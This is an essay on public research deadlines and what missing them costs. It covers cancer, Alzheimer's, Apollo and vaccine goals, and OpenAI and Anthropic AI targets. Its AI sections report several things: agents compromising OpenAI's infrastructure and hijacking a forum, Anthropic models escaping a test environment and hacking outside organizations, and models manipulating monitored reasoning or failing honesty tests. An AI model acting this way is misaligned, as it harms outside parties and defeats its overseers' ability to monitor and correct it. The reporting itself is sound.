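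He also reported that one of OpenAI's main safety tools, monitoring the reasoning a model writes out while it works, was becoming less reliable. Newer models can do more without writing anything out, and they are better at manipulating their own reasoning.

Pachocki wrote that GPT-6 Astra was significantly better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol. But later that month, OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty, according to *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026).

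Much of the 2023 plan has outlasted the team. Pachocki still wants to build an automated researcher and use it to work on alignment. But OpenAI's newer deadlines are for building the researcher, while the deadline it set in 2023 was for solving alignment.

### The intern and the researcher

In October 2025, Altman and Pachocki presented OpenAI's newer goals of having an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and a full AI researcher by March 2028. Altman wrote that "we may totally fail at this goal" but that being open about it was in the public interest, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

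On September 6, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements". It defined the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

Most of OpenAI's evidence was about how much researchers used AI agents. By mid-August, the agents were running for 3.1 workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* pointed out that this measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. Each researcher was also running more experiments than at any time since tracking began in January 2025, but OpenAI noted that its compute had grown a lot too.

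OpenAI also used an AI system to classify whether the agents succeeded, leaving out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Success rates generally rose from January to July, but people had to intervene in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours. High-level planning made up only a tiny part of the agents' output.

OpenAI slowed down for safety despite the deadline. In July, less than two months before the intern was due, the company discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Engadget reported that a few days before announcing the intern, OpenAI dealt with another incident in which its agents had hijacked a German coding forum.

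The 2028 target already has more than one description. The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028* describes a fully autonomous system that can run its own research projects. In September 2026, OpenAI described a researcher that would work "under human supervision". Supervision is probably safer, but a system could meet the newer description without being fully autonomous.

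An automated AI researcher could also help build its own successor, a process called recursive self-improvement. OpenAI wrote in September that it did not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that safety work might not keep up with the models' abilities. It said it would slow down or stop if the risk became unacceptable. Under the 2023 plan, OpenAI would have solved alignment eight months before March 2028, its target date for the automated researcher. It hasn't said when it expects to know how to make full self-improvement safe.

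### Grading its own deadline

Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) pointed out that OpenAI chose the target, decided what counted as reaching it, measured the result and announced its own success. The claim is plausible, and OpenAI published several figures that made its system look less impressive, but outsiders still have to take its word for the result.

The definition sets no pass mark, so it would have been a problem even with outside graders. A system that completes 30% of the well-defined research tasks it gets would meet it, as would one that completes 90%. The goal has also shifted slightly. The Decoder reported in 2025 that OpenAI wanted the intern to speed up human research significantly, whereas the 2026 definition is about the tasks a system can do, which is easier to show. OpenAI wrote that its figures were consistent with many employees'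 impression that agents were "meaningfully accelerating research progress", but warned that overall progress would probably not keep pace with the figures.

Others can also overstate self-reported evidence. OpenAI wrote that attendance had fallen at several teams' help sessions for researchers and that one team had stopped holding them, but Fortune (2026) reported that several teams had stopped holding them.

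OpenAI could fix most of this before March 2028. Outside researchers could choose a set of projects in advance and keep them secret. OpenAI could announce what share of the projects its system must complete, how much human help it may have, and who will judge the results. It could also publish the results even if the system fell short.

In November 2026 OpenAI invited four outside organizations, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, to assess its alignment, safeguards and monitoring from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest, disputes and publication. The assessors could tell the public a lot about whether OpenAI's systems are safe, but OpenAI has not asked them to decide whether it has met its research deadlines.

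Alignment would be harder to judge than an intern's work, because a failed research task is often easy to notice, while a deceptive model might pass every test that people give it. Leike told Filan that he worried more about not knowing how aligned systems were than about systems being insufficiently aligned. Nobody would release a system that everyone agreed was unsafe, but if experts were unsure and each week of delay cost the company a fortune, the pressure to release it would grow. A company judging whether it had met its own alignment deadline would face the same pressure.

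### Anthropic's goal for 2027

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has set a deadline for a tool that might help with this problem. The tool would come from interpretability, the study of what happens inside an AI model. In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that Anthropic's goal was to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027.

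A model computes with simple units called neurons, most of which respond to many unrelated ideas. Researchers have found combinations of neurons, called features, that each correspond to a clearer idea. They can also trace how one feature activates another. When someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas, the feature for Dallas activates one for Texas, which helps activate one for Austin. Anthropic had found more than 30 million features in a medium-sized model. But Amodei thought even a small model might contain a billion or more, in which case the company had found about 3% at most.

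Amodei also said he would "bet strongly" that within five to ten years, interpretability would become a reliable way to diagnose problems even in very advanced AI. That means between 2030 and 2035, at least two years after the end of 2027. The two dates are compatible if finding most problems is much easier than the full diagnosis he had in mind. Otherwise, Anthropic set a goal that its own chief executive did not expect it to meet. The earlier date seems to be based on when interpretability would be needed, because Amodei thought AI systems equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

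"By 2027" is also ambiguous, since it could mean next month or the end of next year. And nobody can tell whether a tool detects most of a model's problems without knowing how many the model has.

Anthropic has tried one way around this. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole in a task, and other teams had to find out what was wrong. Several succeeded, some with the help of interpretability tools. Repeating this with many flaws would give a detection rate that Anthropic could announce as its target. Teams without the tools could try the same models to show how much the tools helped. The test's weakness is that planted flaws may be easier to find than flaws that arise in training.

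*Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, a reply by a researcher who used to be more optimistic, argues that interpretability is not a realistic route to highly reliable safeguards. Researchers who find no sign of deception in a model may have missed it, which is a serious problem while most features remain unidentified.

In September 2026, Pachocki wrote that researchers can discover small mechanisms inside a model but that nobody can fully understand how the whole system works, which suggests that the field still has far to go. Engadget reported that Anthropic's models have broken out of a testing environment and hacked into outside organizations. A tool that met the 2027 goal should usually be able to detect such a tendency before a model acts on it. However, the incident doesn't prove that interpretability tools failed, since Anthropic may not have used them to look for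 this behaviour.

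## What a missed deadline costs in trust and money

An organization that misses a deadline can lose the public's trust, its staff's trust, or its funders' money. It can lose one without losing the others. OpenAI lost two of its best-known scientists when it disbanded its alignment team in May 2024, but investors put another $6.6 billion into the company five months later.

The financial cost is easier to measure than the loss of trust. The obvious place to look is the budget of the National Cancer Institute, which was central to both the 1976 and 2015 deadlines.

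### Cancer budgets after 1976

The institute's budget rose more slowly than prices after the Bicentennial, growing by 31% between fiscal 1976 and 1980 while consumer prices rose by about 45%. Then it stopped growing. The National Cancer Institute's *1993 Fact Book* (1993) adjusts the institute's spending for the cost of biomedical research. On that basis, the institute spent 18% less in 1983 than in 1980 and did not pass the 1980 level again until 1992.

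The rest of NIH did better. The table shows the total appropriations NIH lists for its other main institutes, in millions of dollars, not adjusted for inflation.

| Fiscal year | National Cancer Institute | Other main institutes | Cancer's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | 233 | 879 | 21% |
| 1976 | 762 | 1,303 | 37% |
| 1980 | 1,000 | 2,183 | 31% |
| 1983 | 988 | 2,718 | 27% |
| 1990 | 1,634 | 5,229 | 24% |

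Cancer's share rose steeply during the campaign but had lost most of that gain by 1983. A small part of the fall came from a toxicology programme moving to another institute. These figures could be a starting point for arguing that Congress punished the institute for missing the date.

The timing doesn't fit very well, though. The institute's budget grew by 31% in fiscal 1975 and by only 10% in fiscal 1976, so most of the slowdown came before the deadline. By then the campaigners also had most of the money they had asked for, and such fast growth was likely to slow anyway.

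Congress provided 85% of the institute's request to the White House for 1976 and 95% for 1980, which doesn't look like punishment. But the request grew by only 17% over those four years, far less than inflation. The institute may have asked for less because it expected Congress to refuse.

The cuts of the early 1980s fell mostly on contracts, which many of the 1976 campaigners had favoured. After inflation, spending on research contracts fell by 43% between 1980 and 1983, while spending on project grants stayed level. Scientists had been attacking contract research since before the deadline, so the missed deadline isn't needed to explain this change either.

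Comparing the National Cancer Institute's funding with the rest of NIH's can't isolate the effect of the missed deadline. Other diseases had campaigners who wanted to catch up with cancer's funding, and they could have narrowed the gap even if the deadline had been met. And if the broken promise made Congress doubt all medical research, the other institutes would have lost money too, so the comparison wouldn't show the damage.

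In 1984 the institute's officials announced the goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000, so they evidently did not think deadlines were too dangerous. The Cancer Letter's *Progress Toward Year 2000 Goal Slow, But NCAB Says It’s Too Early* (1990) reported that progress was slow, but that the institute's advisers thought it was too early to judge because the data ended in 1987. The institute's budget grew by 18% after inflation between 1983 and 1989.

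In 1993 congressional committees asked for a review of the cancer programme's achievements since 1971. The reviewers blamed poor coordination, unequal access to care and gaps in funding, and asked for another $240 million for research, according to The Cancer Letter's *NCI, Groups Disagree Over Recovery Of Funds In Cases Of Scientific Fraud* (1994).

### Cancer budgets after the 2015 goal

Von Eschenbach announced his 2015 goal at the end of a boom in NIH funding. The NIH budget had doubled from $13.7 billion in 1998 to $27.2 billion in 2003, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NIH Funding* (2016). After that it grew more slowly than the cost of research. The next table shows the budgets of NIH as a whole and the cancer institute, with the same inflation adjustment.

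| Change since 2003, after inflation | 2006 | 2008 | 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of NIH | −7% | −11% | −16% |
| National Cancer Institute | −7% | −14% | −18% |

The cancer institute did slightly worse than NIH as a whole, and its goal of ending deaths from cancer is only one possible reason. In *A Look Inside the National Cancer Institute Budget Process*, Niederhuber (2007) blamed federal deficits caused by the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq, Hurricane Katrina and preparations for pandemic flu, among other things. As the institute's director, he had a reason not to blame its promises. But the other institutes had made no such promise, and they lost nearly as much.

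The funding squeeze also began twelve years before the deadline, so it can't have been a penalty for missing it. It probably wasn't a penalty for announcing an implausible goal either, because the cancer institute would then have lost much more than the other institutes.

Research budgets were rising when the deadline passed. In December 2015, days before it, Congress gave NIH 6.6% more for fiscal 2016, its largest regular increase since 2003. A few weeks later, Obama announced the first Cancer Moonshot. People were still dying of cancer, so the main reason to fund cancer research remained despite the missed goal. Even after these increases, the National Cancer Institute's 2023 budget bought 13% less research than its 2003 budget, according to the institute.

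### Alzheimer's disease by 2025

Congress unanimously approved the National Alzheimer's Project Act in December 2010, according to the Alzheimer's Impact Movement, an advocacy group. The law required the health department to write a national plan and to speed up the development of treatments that would prevent, halt or reverse the disease, but it set no deadline. The department set one in its first plan, published on May 15, 2012, which aimed to prevent and effectively treat Alzheimer's by 2025.

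Of all the missed deadlines, the Alzheimer's one is the most likely to have raised money. Annual NIH funding for Alzheimer's research grew almost ninefold between 2011 and 2024, while the NIH budget as a whole grew by about half. The deadline could plausibly have helped by giving campaigners an official figure to ask Congress for. In 2014 Congress required NIH to estimate, every year through 2025, what research under the Alzheimer's plan would cost. NIH sends the estimate to the president, and the health department can't change it, much like the cancer institute's budget request since 1971. Campaigners might have obtained such a figure without a deadline, though.

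The results are modest so far. The FDA has given full approval to two drugs, lecanemab in July 2023 and donanemab a year later. Both are antibodies that remove amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. The main trial of lecanemab enrolled about 1,800 people with early Alzheimer's. Over 18 months, patients on a placebo got worse by 1.66 points on an 18-point symptom scale, and patients on the drug by 1.21 points.

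That is a 27% slower decline. If patients decline steadily, someone who takes lecanemab for 18 months ends up about where they would have been after 13 months without it. Specialists disagree about whether patients and their families would notice a difference of less than half a point. Donanemab slowed decline by 29% on the same scale in its own trial. Both drugs can cause swelling and bleeding in the brain. Scans showed swelling in about 13% of patients on lecanemab and 24% of those on donanemab, and investigators linked three deaths to donanemab.

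Even this is only partly due to the plan. The drug company Eisai licensed lecanemab in 2007, five years before anyone in the government named 2025 as a deadline. Companies also ran the decisive trials of both drugs.

As the deadline approached, officials began to mention the date less. When the health department announced its 2021 Alzheimer's plan, the goal still included the words "by 2025", as quoted by ACL, a federal agency for older and disabled people. In ACL's *HHS Releases 2024 Update to the National Plan To Address Alzheimer’s Disease* (2024), the same goal has no date, although the plan itself kept it.

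In its next plan, published in April 2026 after the deadline, HHS said it "celebrates significant progress" toward the goal. It listed the two drugs, two blood tests that help with diagnosis, and more than 80 regions of the genome associated with the disease, and called these "monumental achievements". It conceded that the disease was "not yet entirely" preventable or treatable, which made the goal sound nearly complete, but no treatment is known to prevent the disease and the approved drugs only slow it. The department didn't explain why it had fallen short.

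Few people were in a position to ask about the deadline. GAO reports that the health department held no public meetings of the project's advisory council between January 2025 and February 2026. In August 2025 the department dismissed 11 of the council's 12 non-government members, and the council made no recommendations that year. The department had already stopped publishing a list of targets and time frames in 2020, partly because officials thought few people were interested. GAO itself left out the deadline when it listed the plan's goals.

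By then, Congress had renewed the project through 2035. The extension became law on October 1, 2024, fifteen months before the deadline, even though it must have been clear that nobody would prevent Alzheimer's in the time remaining. In *Approach for Updating National Plan 2026-2035*, department officials Lamont and Okafor proposed to update the goals and release a new plan in late 2026.

### Companies that missed their climate targets

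These cases are too few to show whether misses usually go unpunished, but corporate climate targets provide a much larger sample. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies that had announced targets for cutting their emissions by 2020. It included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of a main category of the company's emissions.

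By their own reports, 633 companies met their targets and 88 missed them. The other 320, almost a third, stopped reporting on the target without disclosing the result. Some had replaced it with a more ambitious target for a later year. But where the researchers could work out the result from a company's published emissions, 63% of the unreported targets would have been misses. If that rate holds for all 320, about 200 companies missed their targets without reporting it, more than twice as many as reported a miss.

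The 88 companies that missed their deadlines said little about it. The researchers found sustainability reports for 78 of them, and only 26 of those reports acknowledged the failure. None of the 88 put out a press release about the result, and journalists covered only three of the failures.

Investors didn't react measurably when companies missed their targets. The misses also didn't lead to worse news coverage, lower environmental ratings or more shareholder protests, except that one agency gave lower ratings to companies that had missed easy targets. The companies' ratings and news coverage had improved when they first announced their targets, so they could benefit from setting a target even if they later missed it.

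The three companies that did get press coverage were FedEx, Kraft Heinz and the clothing maker Gildan. In the days around the articles, shares in Kraft Heinz and FedEx did about 6% and 4% worse than expected, and shareholders submitted environmental proposals at both companies the following year. Two cases are weak evidence, but all three companies had admitted missing their targets, so only companies that admitted a miss may have suffered for it.

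Targets disappeared more often in countries that require companies to disclose environmental information, possibly because companies there had more to lose by admitting they had missed a target. They disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and at companies that journalists already covered closely.

A company usually knows how to cut its emissions, even if it would rather not pay to do it, so missing a target should look worse than failing to cure a disease. This makes the lack of reaction more striking. But a promise to conquer cancer is much more memorable than one corporate target among many, so the study is probably a better guide to obscure research deadlines and milestones than to famous ones.

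### Voters and leaders who back down

People object to broken commitments when someone points them out. Tomz (2007), in *Domestic Audience Costs in International Relations*, asked Americans about an imaginary crisis in which one country invades another. Some read about a president who stayed out from the start, and others about a president who threatened to send troops and then did not. The United States did nothing in either story, but the president who made the threat drew about 16 percentage points more disapproval. The further the president escalated before backing down, the more disapproval he received.

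Voters might have disliked the retreat because it looked weak, not because the president had broken his word. In *Commitment and Consistency in Audience Costs Theory*, Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) therefore tested the opposite case, where a president promises to stay out of a conflict and then sends troops. People punished the president for this too, though less severely.

A leader's reason for changing course also matters. In a similar experiment by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz (2012), a president who backed down lost much less support if he said that new information had changed his mind. Scientists who miss a deadline often have such an explanation, because they have usually learned that the problem is harder than they thought.

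These experiments probably overstate the damage a missed research deadline would do. Participants read about the threat and the retreat within a minute or two, whereas a voter judging a 2015 deadline would have had to remember a speech from 2003. The president in the experiments also chose to back down, so the experiments fit a broken pledge of money or compute better than a scientist's failure to find a cure, which isn't a choice. Attempts to find the same effect in real crises have been inconclusive, partly because leaders who expect punishment avoid making threats they can't carry out.

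### Exaggeration and trust in scientists

There is little direct evidence on whether scientists lose public trust when they miss deadlines. Zubin Master and David Resnik (2013) noted that many scholars claim hype about biotechnology destroys public trust, but hardly anyone had tested the claim.

The closest experiments are about scientists who turn out to be wrong. Charles Ebersole, Jordan Axt and Brian Nosek (2016) surveyed 4,786 American adults and 313 researchers about imaginary scientists whose findings other teams had tried to repeat. Both groups judged a scientist more by how they did their research and responded to the new evidence than by whether the original finding was correct. This suggests a scientist who misses a deadline could keep people's respect by admitting it and investigating why. But missing a deadline breaks a promise, which a failed replication doesn't, and people may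 be more forgiving in a survey than when a relative is ill.

Admitting doubt at the start may also help. In an experiment with news articles about cancer research, Jakob Jensen (2008) found that readers trusted scientists more when the articles described the limitations of their study and attributed these caveats to the scientists themselves. This suggests that von Eschenbach might have lost little by giving the odds of success along with his date.

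National polls show no collapse in trust after either cancer deadline. In the General Social Survey, a long-running American poll, about 40% of people say they have a great deal of confidence in the scientific community, and that share hardly changed between the mid-1970s and the late 2010s. The poll has no question about cancer researchers, so trust in them could have fallen without showing up in the results.

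### Whether anyone checks

If missed deadlines discredit science, trust and funding should fall after a miss, the most famous misses should do the most harm, and officials should find it harder to set the next deadline. If hardly anyone checks whether deadlines are met, officials should get praise for announcing them, hear nothing after a miss, and keep setting new ones.

The record mostly fits the second set of predictions. Since the Bicentennial, government officials have announced cancer goals for 2000, 2015 and 2047, and Congress renewed the Alzheimer's project shortly before its deadline. The best evidence for the first set is the fall in cancer's share of the NIH budget after 1976, but several other things could have caused it.

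Both views can be right about different deadlines, because the average loss of approval depends on how many people notice a miss as well as how much they mind. Journalists covered about 3% of the reported misses in the emissions study. If only 3% of people hear about a miss, and they react as strongly as Tomz's participants, average approval falls by about half a percentage point. If NASA had missed the Moon deadline, nearly everyone would have known, and the loss might have been close to the full 16 points. This is only an illustration, because the two studies measured very different things.

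The official who announces an ambitious date gets the praise for it, but if the date is missed, any loss of trust may fall on a successor or on scientists who never agreed to the date. Von Eschenbach had left the National Cancer Institute nine years before his deadline.

### Researchers and staff

Many researchers know from the start that a deadline is unrealistic. Rettig writes that most of the biomedical scientific community opposed the bill that became the National Cancer Act, so their distrust can't have begun with the missed 1976 date.

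Staff can also see whether managers deliver the resources they promised. Hao Zhao and colleagues (2007) combined 51 studies of employees who felt their employer had broken a promise. These employees were less satisfied, less committed and more likely to intend to leave, but they were not clearly more likely to actually leave. Most of the studies relied on self-reports, and unhappy employees may be quicker to conclude that their employer has broken a promise.

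People left OpenAI, though the complaints were about compute and priorities, not the deadline. Leading AI researchers can easily find another employer, but cancer researchers who distrusted the 2015 goal had fewer alternatives because the National Cancer Institute was the largest source of their grant funding. Most of them probably complained and kept applying for grants.

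## When a fixed date works and what can replace it

Some public deadlines have worked. NASA landed on the Moon by its deadline, the Human Genome Project finished early, and the United States had two COVID-19 vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, though it missed its targets for delivering them.

### Apollo: a date with some slack

When Kennedy set the Moon deadline in May 1961, only one American had been in space, for about 15 minutes. NASA had neither the rocket nor the spacecraft it needed, and nobody knew whether the Moon's surface would support a lander. But most of the remaining problems were engineering problems, which money can help solve.

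NASA's share of the federal budget peaked at about 4.4% in 1966. The same share today would be roughly $300 billion a year, about forty times the National Cancer Institute's budget. In 1976, the target year for a cancer cure, the institute received about 0.2% of federal spending.

The date also had some slack. Robert Seamans, one of NASA's top officials, recalled that a draft of Kennedy's speech named 1967 and that the agency asked for a looser deadline. NASA ended up needing the extra time. On January 27, 1967, a fire killed Gus Grissom, Ed White and Roger Chaffee in their spacecraft during a test on the launch pad. The cabin contained pure oxygen and a lot of flammable material, and the crew could not get out because the hatch opened inward. NASA redesigned the spacecraft and did not fly astronauts again for 20 months.

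Schedule pressure probably contributed to the Apollo 1 fire. The manufacturer had delivered the spacecraft with 113 significant engineering changes unfinished, and flight director Gene Kranz recalled telling his team after the fire that they had been too "gung ho" about the schedule. But NASA had chosen a pure oxygen cabin atmosphere years earlier, mainly to save weight and complexity, and had used it on all its previous crewed flights. Investigators never found the exact source of ignition, so nobody can say that a later deadline would have saved the crew.

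Another successful shortcut was testing all the stages of NASA's Moon rocket together on the first flight instead of adding them one at a time, which saved many months.

### The genome: goals in numbers

The Human Genome Project began in 1990 with a budget of about $3 billion and 15 years to read the roughly three billion chemical letters, or bases, of human DNA. Scientists had known how to read DNA since the 1970s, but doing so cost about $10 a base. At that price the sequence alone would have cost $30 billion, so the plan depended on much cheaper methods.

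The leaders set numerical goals in plans lasting about five years, and revised them as the technology improved. When they finished, they published their results beside the goals.

| Measure | Goal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Markers on the genetic map | 600 to 1,500 | 3,000 (1994) |
| Landmarks on the physical map | 30,000 | 52,000 (1998) |
| Gene-containing DNA read with 99.99% accuracy | 95% | 99% (2003) |
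| Bases read per year | 500 million | More than 1.4 billion (2002) |
| Cost per finished base | 25 cents | Less than 9 cents (2002) |

In May 1998 the biologist Craig Venter announced that a new company, later named Celera, would sequence the human genome in three years. A few months later the publicly funded Human Genome Project moved its target completion date from 2005 to 2003, the fiftieth anniversary of the discovery of DNA's double helix. Falling costs would have allowed an earlier date anyway, so it is hard to say how much the competition contributed to the change.

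In April 2003 the leaders of the Human Genome Project declared the sequence complete. It still had several hundred gaps and left out about 8% of the genome, mostly long repetitive stretches that the machines of the time could not read. Another group published the first gapless human genome in 2022 and added the Y chromosome in 2023. If the goal had been to sequence every base, the project would have missed its original deadline by about 17 years. It was reasonable to aim for only the gene-containing part, but few people who heard "complete" would have known that this was the goal.

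The Human Genome Project never gave a date for its medical benefits. In 2000 President Clinton said the genome would revolutionize the treatment of "most, if not all, human diseases", a goal about as hard to check as conquering cancer.

### Warp Speed: vaccines on time, vaccinations late

In May 2020 the Trump administration announced Operation Warp Speed, which aimed to deliver 300 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine by January 2021. It backed six vaccines of three types and paid companies to manufacture doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked. If each vaccine had a 40% chance of working, independent of the others, there would be a 95% chance that at least one worked. But their chances were not independent, because all six targeted the same protein on the virus.

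The FDA authorized the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine on December 11 and Moderna's a week later. Earlier work deserves much of the credit. Researchers had studied related coronaviruses for years, and Moderna dosed its first volunteer two months before the programme existed. Pfizer took no federal money for development, though the government promised to buy 100 million doses.

President Trump wanted a vaccine before the election on November 3, but regulators did not let this political deadline shorten a safety check. In October the FDA told companies that it expected about two months of safety data after the final dose, which made a vaccine before the election practically impossible.

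The government missed its delivery targets. Officials had said that 20 million Americans would get a first dose by the end of December, but records at the time showed about 2.8 million. The country reached 20 million in late January, when companies had released about 64 million doses, far short of the 300 million target. States had received little money for giving the injections until Congress approved nearly $9 billion on December 21. The government had planned more generously for the difficult science than for the routine work of delivery.

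### What the successes have in common

In all three cases the science was mostly known, outsiders could check the main result, and funding matched the size of the task. The earlier failures suggest that none of these conditions is enough on its own. The goal of halving the cancer death rate by 2000 had a clear measure and a budget request, but nobody knew how to reduce deaths that fast. OpenAI's alignment team had a date, milestones and a leader who accepted responsibility, but the company refused the team much of the compute it asked for.

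The closest comparison is between the vaccines for COVID-19 and HIV. Both efforts had government money and capable scientists. But most people's immune systems clear the coronavirus, so a vaccine only had to imitate that natural response. As Baltimore pointed out in 1997, there were almost no examples of people clearing HIV.

This explanation risks being circular, because any success looks feasible afterwards. It is useful only if people can judge feasibility in advance. They did so for the human genome in 1988, when a committee of the US National Research Council judged that scientists could map and sequence it in about 15 years for $200 million a year. Advance judgments were less accurate for COVID-19, as many experts doubted in early 2020 that a vaccine could arrive within a year.

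The three cases were chosen because they are famous, so they also can't show how often feasible missions succeed. Polio eradication, for example, seemed feasible but missed its deadline. In 1988 the World Health Organization (WHO) resolved to eradicate the disease by 2000, using vaccines that had existed for decades. Cases fell by more than 99%, but the virus still circulates in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The method was workable, but vaccinators could not reach every child, particularly in places at war.

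### Refusing to name a date: malaria

Two groups of experts disagreed in 2019 about whether to set a date for eradicating malaria. A commission convened by the medical journal The Lancet concluded that the world could do it by 2050 and asked for about $2 billion a year in extra spending. A few weeks earlier, WHO's advisory group had also endorsed eradication but declined to give a date or a cost estimate.

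WHO's advisers and the Lancet commission disagreed less about the science than this suggests. The advisers projected that existing tools would leave 11 million cases a year in Africa in 2050, even in their best scenario. The commission also projected that malaria would survive in parts of equatorial Africa on existing trends. It expected better management, new tools and more money to eliminate what remained, and thought a deadline would help to bring these about. The advisers wanted the new tools to be available before anyone set a deadline.

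WHO had reasons to be wary of a fixed date. It had launched a global malaria eradication campaign in 1955 and abandoned the goal in 1969. Funding and interest declined, and malaria returned to several countries that had nearly eliminated it. But the commission could reply that a goal with no date gives governments an excuse to wait.

WHO does use nearer dates. It aims to cut the rates of malaria cases and deaths by at least 90% between 2015 and 2030, with smaller cuts due in 2020 and 2025. These targets have made it clear that progress is too slow. WHO estimated about 610,000 deaths in 2024, more than in 2019, although the population at risk had also grown. The commission's date does not seem to have brought the acceleration the commission called for. But governments never adopted that date, so this is a poor test of whether such a date could work.

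Refusing to name a date protects credibility, but campaigners lose a memorable slogan and nobody has to explain a missed deadline. WHO's intermediate targets restore some accountability.

### A deadline that bends

A sponsor can also make a deadline flexible. Green and Taylor (2016), in *Breakthroughs, Deadlines, and Self-Reported Progress*, worked out the best contract for a project that needs two breakthroughs, such as finding a promising drug and then showing that it works. The sponsor can see when the project is finished but has to take the researcher's word about the first breakthrough. The researcher can secretly divert the money elsewhere, such as to a pet project, and makes no progress while doing so.

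If the project needs only one breakthrough, a single fixed deadline is best. The researcher earns a reward for success, which shrinks as the deadline approaches. A longer deadline makes success more likely, but the sponsor then has to offer a larger reward, because the researcher has more time in which to divert money. The best deadline is

*T* = (1/*λ*) ln((*λΠ* − *c*)/*φ*),

where *λ* is the yearly rate of breakthroughs when the researcher works honestly, *Π* is what the finished project is worth to the sponsor, *c* is its yearly cost and *φ* is what a year of diverted funding is worth to the researcher.

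Suppose a breakthrough takes one year on average, success is worth $10 million, the work costs $1 million a year and diverting the money is worth $500,000 a year. The best deadline is then ln(18), or about 2.9 years. As the value of diverting the money falls toward zero, the best deadline grows without limit. The deadline here only prevents misuse of the money, whereas in Bonatti and Hörner's model it stops partners from waiting for each other.

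A single deadline works badly when a project needs two breakthroughs. Suppose each takes a year on average and three months remain. A researcher who needs one more breakthrough has a 22% chance of finishing, but one who still needs both has less than a 3% chance and will probably give up and divert the money. The sponsor can't solve this by cancelling every project that reports no progress, because researchers would then report progress even when they had made none.

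Green and Taylor's contract solves this in four steps. The figures use the same example, with two breakthroughs.

1. The sponsor guarantees funding up to a soft deadline, after almost three years, and asks for no reports before then.
2. At the soft deadline, the sponsor asks whether the first breakthrough has happened. A researcher who says yes gets about 16 more months to finish, and this second deadline is final.
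3. A researcher who says no goes on probation. From then on the sponsor cancels the project at random, with about a 6% chance each month.
4. A researcher who reports the breakthrough during probation also gets 16 months to finish.

Researchers gain nothing by falsely claiming progress, because the claim brings 16 months of funding to divert and probation without a breakthrough also lasts 16 months on average. A researcher who has made progress wants to report it, because the sponsor might otherwise cancel the project. Because the cancellation date is random, researchers never face a known final month in which honest work becomes pointless. In this example, a project that enters probation still has about a 42% chance of success.

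The contract's drawback is that the sponsor sometimes has to cancel a good project. In the example, about 93% of projects succeed, and the other 7% would have succeeded with unlimited time. An official would find it hard to defend cancelling research at random. In a later model by Feng, Westerfield and colleagues, a sponsor who cannot commit to random cancellation gives the contractor more time instead, which resembles what governments usually do.

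Green and Taylor also assume that everyone knows the project can succeed. Their contract therefore fits a case like the genome project much better than a search for a cure that may not exist. The genome project already had methods, and its progress was hard for outsiders to judge.

A sponsor who can measure progress directly may not need a date. In a newer model, from *Optimal Project Management* (Bonatti, Cetemen and Toikka, 2026), the sponsor stops a project once it falls too far from its target, however long it has been running. This avoids punishing a team that is late but close to finishing. However, a sponsor who can see progress but not effort gives up sooner than would be ideal and does best by choosing a less ambitious target. Many research missions also lack a reliable measure of how far they are from finishing.

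### Staged dates: the Genesis Mission

A government can instead divide a distant goal into nearer tasks, each with a date. The Trump administration's *Executive Order 14363—Launching the Genesis Mission* (2025) did this for a programme that uses AI to speed up science. It required the Department of Energy to build a shared platform of computers, data and AI models, and to choose problems for researchers to solve with it. The table shows three of the dates. Other deadlines, at 90, 120 and 240 days, covered inventories, plans and a review of robotic laboratories.

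| Due | Task | What happened publicly |
|---|---|---|
| January 23, 2026 | Send the president's science adviser at least 20 challenges | The department published 26 on February 12 |
| August 21, 2026 | "Seek to demonstrate" that the platform can begin work on at least one challenge | The department showed a recorded demonstration on July 22 |
| November 24, 2026 | Report to the president on the first year | The department published a fact sheet |

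This record is fairly good. *DOE Prepares Scientific Challenges for Genesis Mission* (Zhang, 2026) reported that the list came out 20 days after the first date, but the order only required the department to submit it by then, so the department may have met the deadline. The demonstration came a month early, but *Energy Department demos Genesis Mission platform* (FedScoop, 2026) reported that it followed several delays and false starts, and that some people in the audience were slightly disappointed to see a video. Because the requirement was only to "seek to demonstrate," the department could also have met it by trying and failing.

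The department set some later dates itself. In July it expected to announce its remaining large research awards by mid-September. It announced 12 of them on October 8, along with six smaller ones, according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026). A delay of a few weeks hardly matters for a ten-year programme, but the public could see it because the department had given a date.

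The department's main goal for the mission, doubling the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, is much harder to check and does not appear in the order. Doubling in ten years means growth of about 7% a year, but the department has not specified what should grow. The Department of Energy's *The Energy Department is Delivering on President Trump's Genesis Mission* (2026) lists 297 research projects, 369 institutions, a new supercomputer and $2.5 billion in tools and computing from partners. These figures measure how much the mission has started, but not whether scientists are discovering more.

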